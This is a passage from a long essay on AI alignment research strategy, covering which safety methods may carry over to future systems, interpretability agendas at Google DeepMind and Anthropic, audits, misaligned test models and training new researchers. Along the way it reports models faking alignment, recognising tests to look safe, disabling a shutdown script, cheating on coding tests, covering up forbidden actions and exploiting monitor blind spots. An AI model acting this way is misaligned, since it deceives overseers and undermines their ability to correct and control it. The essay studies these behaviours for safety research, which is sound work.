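Training on long-term goals in the world, his greatest worry, may also eventually lead an AI to pretend to share its developers' aims so that they won't change its own. Training that rewards only results then no longer corrects the hidden aims, because an AI that is pretending still gets good results. A jump caused by a lot of training on long-term goals would use familiar methods, but much of the evidence from earlier models, which had little of this training, might no longer apply.

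Some readers thought Hubinger was too pessimistic. One argued that reward training selects only weakly for dangerous traits, so it would take an enormous amount of such training to overcome the good behaviour that models learn from text. The same reader thought today's AI is already evidence about the hard parts of the problem, because it shows that intelligence needn't look like ruthless pursuit of a goal.

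*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even at the steam-engine level of difficulty, where Hubinger expects developers to succeed, we would probably still die unless governments and developers took extinction more seriously. A faulty steam engine at worst kills its driver, and engineers can then build a better one. If the methods that worked on the last safe AI model leave out one thing the next model needs, developers may not get a second attempt.

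### What smaller steps show

Nobody can test in advance whether results will carry over to a dangerous system, so the evidence comes from smaller changes between models. The methods that Anthropic's agents invented in August carried over to somewhat larger models, but the idea from the April study that was tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear improvement. Neither study involved a jump in ability or a new way of training.

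In early 2023, Hubinger and his co-authors argued that a model trained only to predict text would remain a predictor and not turn into an agent with aims of its own. That prediction has since held through a large increase in scale. The argument was about what that kind of training rewards, which didn't change as the models grew.

Some failures have carried over too. Before language models became the dominant kind of AI, AI agents exploited mistakes in their reward functions, and one paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Language models now cheat on coding tests. Hubinger also reports a newer problem, in which models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's real training environments went on to misbehave in other, much more serious ways.

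The evidence is thin, but kinds of failure seem to persist for longer than particular fixes keep working. Researchers could learn more by choosing a method in advance, applying it unchanged to the next generation of models and publishing the result even if it fails. Developers usually adjust their methods for each new model, so a good result doesn't show how they would have done with only one try.

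### Reasoning that people can read

Many safety methods rely on models writing out their reasoning before they act. Most of the misaligned behaviour found by 2025 was easy to detect, partly because models described their plans in this reasoning. Investigators of July's attack also relied on transcripts.

Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the most capable models of 2026, reportedly reveal less in their written reasoning than earlier models did. If these reports are right, reading a model's reasoning is becoming less informative as capability grows, even without a new kind of system. This could happen without the models hiding anything, because a model that can do more of a task without writing it down leaves less for people to read.

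Hubinger thinks a model's written reasoning can be trusted to some degree when the model needs the text to solve the problem. Otherwise, he thinks it would reveal the model's real intentions only by luck, and he would rather train models to report those intentions honestly.

He has more hope for tools that examine a model's internal activity. A more capable model can get better at behaving well during a test, but it isn't clear that it gets better at not thinking about the test while it does so. This is a reason to expect such tools to stay useful for longer, though they still have to be good enough to detect those thoughts.

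### Which results are likely to last

The family tree suggests sorting present research by the age of the branches it depends on. A result that depends only on older branches, such as neural networks or learning from rewards, should hold through more changes than one that depends on the newest. Reading a model's written reasoning depends on a development from 2024, so it could be among the first methods to stop working. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above.

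| Product of research | After a jump in present methods | In a new kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviours | Uncertain | Unlikely to last |
| Measuring tools | Internal tools better than behavioural tests | Most need rebuilding |
| Experimental findings | Likely, if the cause is understood | Only if the same cause is present |
| Concepts | Likely | Likely for the most general |
| Habits of investigation | Very likely | Very likely |

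Trained behaviours are the most fragile, because a new system has to learn them again. After a jump, developers could reuse the training data and would still start from a model that has learned from human text. They could also make good behaviour more robust. In an experiment Hubinger describes, researchers gave a model documents about a fictional kind of AI with bad traits. They then trained it to show some of those traits, and it picked up the others without further training. Good traits might spread in the same way, so that training a model on traits people can check also produces some that are harder to verify. A system that doesn't learn by imitation would probably gain much less from this.

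Some measuring tools would carry over much better than others. Behavioural tests can run on almost any system, but a capable system may recognise that it is being tested, and one that keeps learning may change after it passes. Tools that read internal activity don't depend on the system's cooperation. Their general methods might work on another neural network, but people would have to work out again what its internal signals mean, and there might not be time for that if the system arrived abruptly. Secure test environments depend least on how the AI works, although a much more capable system is more likely to escape from them.

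Experimental findings are more useful when people know the cause. How often a certain model blackmails people in tests is little help in predicting what its successors will do. It is more useful to know that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave worse in general, and that telling it during training that the cheating is allowed can reduce this effect. The danger of rewarding cheating might carry over to any system that learns from rewards. The remedy is less likely to carry over, because it probably depends on how language models interpret instructions. Deliberately misaligned models are useful here because, as Transformer explains, they let researchers see how easily misalignment arises and which remedies work where success can be measured.

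General concepts usually carry over from one kind of AI to another, but not always. The idea that an AI will exploit a badly specified reward held for game-playing agents and also holds for language models. The related fear of a "literal genie", which carries out the exact words of a request with disastrous results, fits current chatbots badly because they usually understand what people mean. Byrnes expects this problem to return with systems that get their aims from a few lines of code. Because a concept can seem obsolete for years and then matter again, researchers should record the conditions under which it applies.

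Habits of investigation depend least on which system is being studied. They include keeping some tests secret, looking for ways a model could pass without being safe, and asking what result would show that a method had failed. Anthropic's researchers needed all of these to catch their agents cheating, and they would need them with a brain-like system too. But these habits take time to apply, and someone with only a few weeks to study an unfamiliar system may be able to do little more than recognise that it isn't safe to run.

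## Which research agendas pay off: ready-to-use techniques and foundational science

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and finds within days that it is far more capable than anyone expected. Competitors are perhaps two months behind. The company's safety staff can test the model, adjust its training and decide whether anyone may use it, but they have no time to start a research programme, so they have to work with whatever people prepared beforehand.

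Developers would probably want ready-to-use techniques, meaning methods tested and documented well enough to apply within weeks. A monitor they could switch on the same day or a test for hidden objectives with a known error rate would be useful. A promising idea that still needed two years of work would hardly help them.

Foundational work is research into concepts, theory or mechanisms that would take years to become useful at human speed. One argument for it is that the new model might defeat every method the staff have prepared. For example, if the model reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, a monitor that relies on written reasoning would not work. Staff who only know how to run their tests might then trust a misleading clean result. Understanding why each test used to work would give them a better chance of noticing that the reason no longer holds.

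But foundational work has a large disadvantage because it takes longer to be ready. By Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the important decisions about AI will come, a technique that takes 18 months to develop would be ready for at least 85% of what matters, and a ten-year programme starting now for about 40%. The programme's results would have to be about twice as useful to make up for the delay, or more than four times as useful with tlevin's weights for leverage. They could conceivably be that useful, because ready-to-use techniques overlap. For example, a tenth monitor that reads written reasoning adds little if it fails on the same model as the other nine.

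### Four tests of readiness

A method isn't ready just because a paper reports a good result. A developer with only weeks to act would need to know four things about it:

1. Whether it works. The best evidence comes from models similar to the new one, and from people who had no part in inventing the method.
2. What it costs to apply, in computing power, staff time and lost usefulness.
3. How long it takes to apply, including any data the developer has to collect and any extra model it has to train.
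4. Whether a developer is prepared to use it. Ideally, its staff have already run the method on their own systems and agreed what they will do if the result is bad.

A method has to pass all four tests, so a low chance of passing any one of them makes it unlikely to help. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of working, a 90% chance of being cheap enough and an 80% chance of being quick enough, but only a 20% chance that a developer will use it. If these are independent, it has a 13% chance of helping. Making it certain to work would raise this only to 14%, while doubling the chance of use would raise it to 26%.

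The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, is readier for use in some respects than in others. The lens reads out concepts that a language model represents partway through its processing. It takes little compute to use, because it needs only one linear map for each layer of the network. Adopting it should be fairly quick, since the code is public and people who already use the previous version can swap it in directly, though a developer would have to fit a new lens to a new model. The evidence for it is weaker, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

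### Google DeepMind turns away from full reverse-engineering

Mechanistic interpretability uses a neural network's internal workings to explain its behaviour. In its most ambitious form, researchers try to reverse-engineer the network almost completely, so that they could be certain it isn't deceiving them. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on this. If that figure is comparable with Transformer's count of about 600 researchers in 2025, they make up a sixth to a third of the field.

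In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had dropped this aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team now starts from a goal that would matter for dangerous AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It then looks for a "proxy task", a problem on a current model that lets researchers objectively check their progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods before inventing new ones. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that passes an objective test.

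The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few concepts from a very large dictionary. For the first half of 2024, the team mostly tried to make this re-expression more accurate, and Nanda and colleagues think they learned little from it. Nobody knew how accurate it had to be for any practical purpose. They learned much more once they tried to use the tool. They had expected it to produce detectors that were more reliable on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. It was good, however, at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about.

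Their favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team recorded how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activity as it worked, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed out that years of work towards a near-complete understanding of models had contributed nothing to this result. The subtraction could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it did.

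Sometimes a simpler method is enough. In some runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When they told the model that shutdown did, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues also give technical reasons to think that full reverse-engineering is still far off. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts can compensate. Models now work through long chains of partly random steps, which are much harder to trace than a single answer. The team thinks one more researcher would probably do more good on a proxy task, though it doesn't want everyone to abandon reverse-engineering.

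### Objections to working from proxy tasks

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that people rarely make important discoveries by planning for impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Ngo worried that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on understanding intelligence without knowing what they had given up. Rohin Shah replied that many people think smaller steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Another commenter noted that open-ended curiosity had also produced much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

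Ngo's objection is strongest if a dangerous system arrives late and abruptly. Twenty years is long enough for unplanned science to produce useful results, and nobody today can choose good proxy tasks for an unknown system of 2045. The objection is much weaker if the system arrives in 2028. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do, because researchers enjoy that work most.

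A proxy task can also stop measuring what people care about. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie. It could score very well and still miss every strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for such flaws in their own tests, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their proposal, asks when, how and by whom this should be done. If there is no window for automating alignment work, researchers might first learn that a proxy is flawed from a failure on the dangerous system itself.

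*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly complains that research judged by a metric survives because it beat the metric, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. This is a real danger, but a proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model behaved badly can predict the smallest prompt change that would stop the behavior, then try that change.

The approach also has a drawback that matters mainly in no-window worlds. When the available proxies are poor, Nanda and colleagues would usually wait for better models to study. They think detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers is extremely important, but are too unsure what such models will look like to work on it productively. Waiting is reasonable if the first such models are weak, but the work will never happen if the first one is dangerous.

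### Anthropic's 6-to-18-month horizon

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to explain fully how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is starting new work on how models think, at different levels of abstraction.

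One reason is that the newest models' written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models, so tools that inspect internal activity are more urgent. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such an incident often need to know what the model was "thinking", or what in its instructions or surroundings led it to act. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

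The team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Using them before they are fully proven may be a good way to find out where they fail, as long as other safeguards are in place.

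The strongest reason to doubt the decision is that a company has to investigate its own incidents anyway. Outside researchers who adopt the same eighteen-month horizon may only duplicate work that customers and regulators would have demanded. That horizon also ends in mid-2028, so the approach offers little if advanced AI arrives late and abruptly, unless the basic science the team has kept turns out to be useful then.

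### Whether time or slow progress drove the change

For Google DeepMind, slow progress seems to have been the main reason. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers. Nanda and colleagues would want frequent feedback from proxy tasks even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because they think it makes research faster. They do want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value work that is useful within two to five, because they think scenarios where advanced AI arrives early are the most important to influence. That reasoning is close to the concentration argument, but most of their case doesn't depend on it.

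Time mattered more at Anthropic, although mostly because of problems that already exist. If AI capabilities stopped improving tomorrow, the team would still have incidents to investigate, but it would worry less about models whose reasoning people can't read. The old agenda was also less attractive because a full explanation was difficult to reach, and it is hard to say what the team would have chosen if that agenda had been going well.

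These decisions therefore support the concentration argument less than they might seem to. Disappointing results would justify DeepMind's change whether the window is long, short or missing, and current incidents would justify much of Anthropic's.

### Signs that networks may be easier to understand

Researchers who changed course because progress was slow could have reason to change back if it speeds up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too early. They had found single neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to untangle those concepts before they can study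 the network, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do that.

Cammarata thinks most such neurons expanded from a single job. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. In a preliminary study of a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activity separately) and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

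The exact percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, but other work points the same way. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a separate project under Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. It found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

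Knowing what each neuron does still doesn't explain a decision that thousands of neurons make together. The long chains of reasoning that troubled the DeepMind team also remain hard to trace. Still, if these results hold up, AI agents could run the necessary experiments in large numbers, and foundational work on networks might take months instead of decades. OpenAI may also be willing to use this work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

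### Training a model's character

The same considerations apply to research on the training that gives a model its character. Developers already do this training for every model, so they can adopt a better method at little cost and without a new organisation. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described one such method, model spec midtraining. The model first learns the content of its spec, the document that sets out how it should behave, which helps it apply later alignment training to new situations. This is useful because nobody can give a model examples of every situation it will meet.

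If there is no window for automating alignment work, character training is one of the few agendas that can make the dangerous system itself safer, rather than only reveal that it is dangerous. But it may not carry over to a new kind of system, and nobody can safely test how a character holds up once a system has real power.

If the window is short, giving the first AI researchers a better character would let people trust them with more work. If it is long, AI would probably redo most of the detailed work on character, as Claude Sonnet 5 partly did for an early Claude Opus 4.8, but people would still have to decide what kind of character to aim for.

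### Audits and behavioural tests

An audit can give a developer a reason not to run a dangerous model, though it can't repair the model. The public record of what audits find is growing. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for instance, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use. In a world with no window for automating alignment work, an audit helps only if the tests already exist and the company will act on a bad result. It can also do harm if the model recognises the tests and gets a clean result, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

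People can look for some of these weaknesses in advance. Anthropic built SLEIGHT-Bench, a benchmark of transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems. A developer could run its own monitor on these transcripts long before it has a dangerous model to watch.

Audits may matter most in a short window, because people have to decide whether an AI researcher is safe before they use it, and a quick audit leaves more time for its work. In a long window, automated researchers also need tests to find out what to improve, as Anthropic's agents did in August. AI will probably write most of these tests eventually, so the early ones have the most lasting value.

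### Tools that read internal activity

Natural language autoencoders are among the most practical recent tools for examining a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One turns the model's internal activity at a given word into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which they measure like this:

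fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

They helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept inferring that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

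The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes include details that aren't in the text, such as a king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

With no window for automating alignment work, a developer would have to train two more large models before it could use this tool on the new system. That could take too long, although the public code would help. In a short window, such tools could explain why an AI doing research did something suspicious, so people would know whether to stop using it or fix a fault. In a long window, AI would improve the tools quickly, but people would still need a way to check that AI.

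### Supervising work that people can't check

Methods for supervising hard-to-supervise tasks are the least ready of the practical agendas. Anthropic's April experiment with a weak teacher is a recent example, but the researchers could score it only because they knew the right answers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers could make such experiments more realistic by not looking at a current model's outputs and showing them only to a weaker model, as if the outputs were too advanced for people to judge.

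These methods do little if there is no window, because there is hardly any AI research to check. They might still help a developer avoid rewarding the new system for work that only looks good, but only if the methods were already mature.

Better supervision could help far more in a long window than in a short one. Suppose again that people can use only 5% of AI labour, and that better supervision raises this to 10%. In the three-world example, total usable work, human and AI, then rises from 6 to 11 times all human work in the long-window world, and from 1.15 to 1.3 times in the short-window world. If each doubling of usable work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the gain is about 8.7 points in the long-window world and 1.8 in the short-window world. These figures overstate how much today's researchers would contribute, since people and AI in a long window would also work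 on supervision. But supervision research is unusual among human work because it becomes more valuable as AI labour grows.

### Models made misaligned on purpose

Researchers can't tell whether an auditing method finds hidden objectives unless they test it on a model whose objective they already know. In a blind exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it using the model and a sample of its training data. Nanda and colleagues admired the exercise but pointed out that some of the data was obviously suspicious, so a team could do well with little more than a clever search.

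Later work on the same test model helped answer this criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than those with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data.

With no window, test models help indirectly, because a developer would know which audits had worked on a known case. In a short window, people could use test models to check AI auditors quickly, for example by planting a flaw and seeing whether an auditor reports it. In a long window, AI could build many more test models. However, a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, so Nanda and colleagues prefer test models with one specific bad property to models meant to resemble a future misaligned AI in general.

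### Mathematical and conceptual theory

Theory is the slowest of the six agendas and the least tied to present systems. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) shows how early some of this work is. The essay began with the idea that circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, compete to survive training much as organisms compete in evolution. But the predictions vary greatly depending on how a circuit is defined. The writer now thinks people first need a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of.

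A developer with two months to act can't use an unfinished definition. If there is no window for automating alignment work, theory would have to be largely complete to help directly, but staff might learn from even partial theory that a familiar test doesn't apply to an unfamiliar system. A short window leaves little time to turn theory into methods. In a long window, theory may be most useful for giving AI precise statements to prove.

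### How the six agendas compare

The ratings in the table are for work that is done well. Entries marked with an asterisk are based on judgement. The others are based at least partly on results with present models, although nobody has seen any of the three worlds.

| Agenda | No window | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training character | High with present methods, low for a new kind of system* | High* | Low: AI has already done part of this work |
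| Audits and behavioural tests | Medium, if the developer is willing to stop* | High: audits have found faults before release | Medium: automated researchers need targets |
| Interpretability tools | Medium, if there is time to fit them* | High: they have traced a fault to its cause | Medium* |
| Supervising work people can't check | Low* | Medium* | High* |
| Misaligned test models | Medium* | High: they have helped to compare auditing tools | Low* |
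| Theory | Low, but least tied to present systems* | Low* | Medium* |

Thirteen of the 18 entries are judgements, including every entry in the no-window column. People can observe how well a tool helps researchers today, but not how it would perform on a system that arrives without warning.

Audits and interpretability tools are the only agendas without a low rating. They are useful in every world because people need to know what is wrong with a system whether they plan to shut it down, repair it or use it as a researcher. Both improve with practice on current models, and developers already use them.

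Character training is useful in worlds with a short window for automating alignment work, or none, because developers can apply it without changing how they work. Test models are useful in the same worlds, mainly because they provide evidence about other methods. An auditing tool that has found several planted objectives is much closer to being ready for use than one that has only produced plausible explanations.

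Supervision research is rated highly because of its value in worlds with a long window, so it is a good choice for someone who expects a great deal of help from AI but a poor one for someone who expects none. Theory is rated lowest overall, but it may be the only agenda that is more useful the less familiar the dangerous system is. Its low rating for worlds with no window would be wrong if most of those worlds involved a new kind of system that arrived late enough for theorists to finish their work.

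## Whether trained researchers are the asset that lasts

Anyone choosing among these six agendas has to guess how long the window will be, but researchers can switch later. A method for supervising large amounts of AI research has little use if there is no window, yet the person who developed it could still help to test the dangerous system. Forethought similarly points out that work aimed at an early arrival of AI also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. On this view, trained researchers may be worth more than the results they produce now.

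The three-world example gives a rough estimate of the value of this flexibility. Extra work that helps only in the no-window world has a value of 0.2, while a person who is equally useful in all three worlds has a value of 0.28, or 40% more. Staying flexible is therefore better as long as it reduces what the person can do by less than about 29%. With the chances of success from the logistic version, that limit rises to about a third.

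But these figures depend on people finding out which world they are in early enough to switch. They may have years if the window is long, but if a dangerous system arrives abruptly, they will find out only once it exists. So switching is easiest where extra human work helps least, and anyone who waits for proof that there is no window will prepare too late. Teams can switch with a few months' notice. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both changed their main aims, and Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its six-week training delay.

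### What people would do in each world

If there is no window for automating alignment work, researchers would have to adapt existing methods to an unfamiliar system within weeks. Much of that work may fall to engineers. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from putting its results into production. People in production roles have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn this outside the companies, which mostly fill these roles from their own engineering staff.

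In a short window, people would mostly direct AI researchers and check their work. If 600 people shared 50,000 AI workers, each person would direct about 83. If every AI worker produced one result a week that took an hour to check, each person would need about 83 hours a week to check everything. People would have to choose what to check, and an experienced researcher should choose better. According to MATS's interviewees, senior engineers already get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones because they notice badly designed code and have the AI correct it. Junior engineers often accept the code, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

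In a long window, people would set problems, judge results and decide which AI systems to trust. Some of this work may not need years of training. A reporter for Transformer asked Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, about standard tests for whether an AI is ready to do alignment research. Herd called it a great idea that wasn't being widely pursued and added, "You are functioning as an alignment researcher." Judging whether to believe such a test's results is harder, and probably takes experience with tests that turned out to be misleading.

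### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment research, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical headcount since 2010 rises by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. At that rate there would be about 1,060 technical researchers in 2028 and 27,000 in 2045. The field could therefore be much larger if a dangerous system arrives late, although the 2045 figure is not a forecast.

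The count relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and the final number for each organisation is an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed the estimates for past years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and suggested the present count might be too low by 50–100%. The analysis also assumes each organisation has always been its present size. This makes the early figures too high, so the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year.

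Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, wrote in 2026 of "a few thousand researchers". One year's growth can't explain the gap between that figure and the 2025 count, so the two probably cover different groups of people. The organisations also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through research fellowships this year, about twice as many as the 2025 count found in the whole field. Growth of 21% on 600 technical researchers would add only about 126 jobs a year. Even if the count is much too low and some people attend several fellowships, the programmes seem to be training far more people than the field can employ.

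According to the MATS interviews, employers lack senior people with time to supervise newcomers, so they look for recruits who can work almost unaided. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS gives figures that show the same strain. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50% a year, and applications from would-be fellows even faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of fellowship applicants.

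### How long training takes

Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) describes one of the fastest routes into alignment research. He recommends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of small projects lasting one to five days each, then sprints of one to two weeks that can grow into a full project. With a good mentor, newcomers can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. The whole process might take half a year. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it needs little computing power and experiments give quick results, so other kinds of research may take longer.

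The main MATS programme lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026. Promising fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page puts the recent acceptance rate at roughly 80%. With the two-week break in between, the full course takes about 9 to 15 months. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Kidd has also written that training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of the knowledge passes from mentor to apprentice without being written down.

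Nobody has a good figure for how long it takes to develop a senior researcher's judgement. The table assumes three years and shows how many months of work a new researcher could do before the window closes.

| Training starts | Training takes | 3-month window | 1-year window | 5-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the window opens | 6 months | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| When the window opens | 1 year | 0 | 0 | 48 |
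| When the window opens | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| A year earlier | 6 months | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| A year earlier | 1 year | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| A year earlier | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Training helps in a three-month window only if people begin it beforehand, though a one-year window leaves some time for a fast learner who starts when it opens. If either window opens soon, most of the senior judgement available will come from people who already have that judgement now.

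Training also takes mentors' time when it may be most valuable. Suppose a mentor spends half a day a week on a trainee for six months, and the trainee then does a quarter as much useful work as the mentor. The trainee needs about ten weeks to make up for the mentor's lost time, so training that starts when the window opens breaks even only if the window lasts about eight and a half months or more.

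That calculation assumes that AI can't do the trainee's work. If AI can do that work for a few dollars an hour, the mentor's time is wasted however long the window lasts. The value of training depends on how long a new researcher can add something to what AI already does, which could be much shorter than the window. If AI overtakes newly trained researchers three months into a five-year window, someone who starts a six-month course when the window opens will finish too late to help.

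### When to stop training newcomers

*Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical*, a 2025 LessWrong post, asked when people should stop preparing for careers in technical safety. The writer assumes that an alignment MVP is possible, because otherwise people should simply stop once they have solved alignment or AI has taken over. The writer mostly agrees that research done now has some value even if timelines are short, but thinks that very short timelines remove the reason to train new researchers. For example, if an AI that could safely solve alignment were coming tomorrow, there would be little point in running the MATS training program that summer.

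The writer expected few jobs managing fleets of AI researchers and thought novices probably shouldn't get them. It would matter more to make sure companies build a safe AI researcher, give it the alignment problem and act on its answer before they build something they can't destroy. Learning interpretability probably wouldn't help much with that. People might still work usefully alongside AI for "weeks to years", but this range is too wide to plan a career around, because almost everyone starting now would finish training in time if the period lasted several years, but hardly anyone would if it lasted a few weeks.

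The post asks for signs that would warn newcomers about a year ahead. It mentions AI that invents and tests new methods for controlling other AI, and a weaker system that only designs benchmarks. Chen and colleagues have since had agents invent and test fixes for ten alignment failures. But when Li and colleagues asked an agent to build a benchmark without human guidance, the result was far too easy. So the case for stopping has become stronger for people who would mainly run experiments than for people who would find new failures and work out how to measure them.

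The date when AI research becomes fully automated matters most for recruitment that takes many years to produce results. Forethought considers outreach to high school and college students much less valuable if that happens by 2027 than if it happens in 2035 or 2045. By the later dates, today's recruits would have had time to become mentors themselves.

Kairos and Constellation think that motivated junior people can learn to manage projects, run organisations and found new ones quickly enough to be useful, even if there are less than three years left. They see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top tenth, and think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work. Organisations tell them that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. Kairos and Constellation were advertising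 a three-month residency for such generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But getting a company to use a safe AI researcher well, as the LessWrong writer wants, is largely a job for people with these skills.

MATS is still expanding and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Expanding makes sense if the window opens gradually or much later, or if enough fellows turn out to be good at choosing problems. It makes less sense if most of them learn to run experiments that others have specified.

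### Which skills keep their value

Africa expects strategic judgement to be the last research skill that AI takes over. He advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out research plans, and to support senior researchers with good taste instead. He also suggests hiring people who have thought hard about how to organise large groups. Theorists may have somewhat longer than experimenters before their work is automated, because he tentatively expects automation of well-defined mathematical work to lag by 6 to 12 months.

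MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, but at the time employers still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Fellowships that serve this demand are preparing people for jobs that employers expect to become scarcer. Many researchers also develop their judgement in these jobs, so if AI takes over this work, the field will need another way to produce senior researchers.

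Judgement is hard to teach directly. Nanda explains that research taste develops slowly because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. He tells beginners to ignore it at first and to get a project from a mentor or extend an existing paper. MATS's interviewees described taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. The *TASTE* comparison found that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are promising. An apprentice may therefore simply pick up one mentor's preferences.

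Commenters on Kidd's essay disagreed about whether MATS teaches judgement at all. One critic claimed that half the fellows in recent cohorts couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed and said that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen. He approved of fellows now spending more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. He accepted that a smaller proportion seemed inclined to develop new agendas, but thought their total number had generally grown. Neither side presented data that would settle the matter.

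This dispute matters because people can't change direction well unless they understand why their work was useful. Nanda often sees newcomers working on methods that experienced researchers have already abandoned. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes each fellowship project as a bet on what the field will need. If the bet fails, a fellow who learned only one technique has less to fall back on than one who also learned how to choose the next project.

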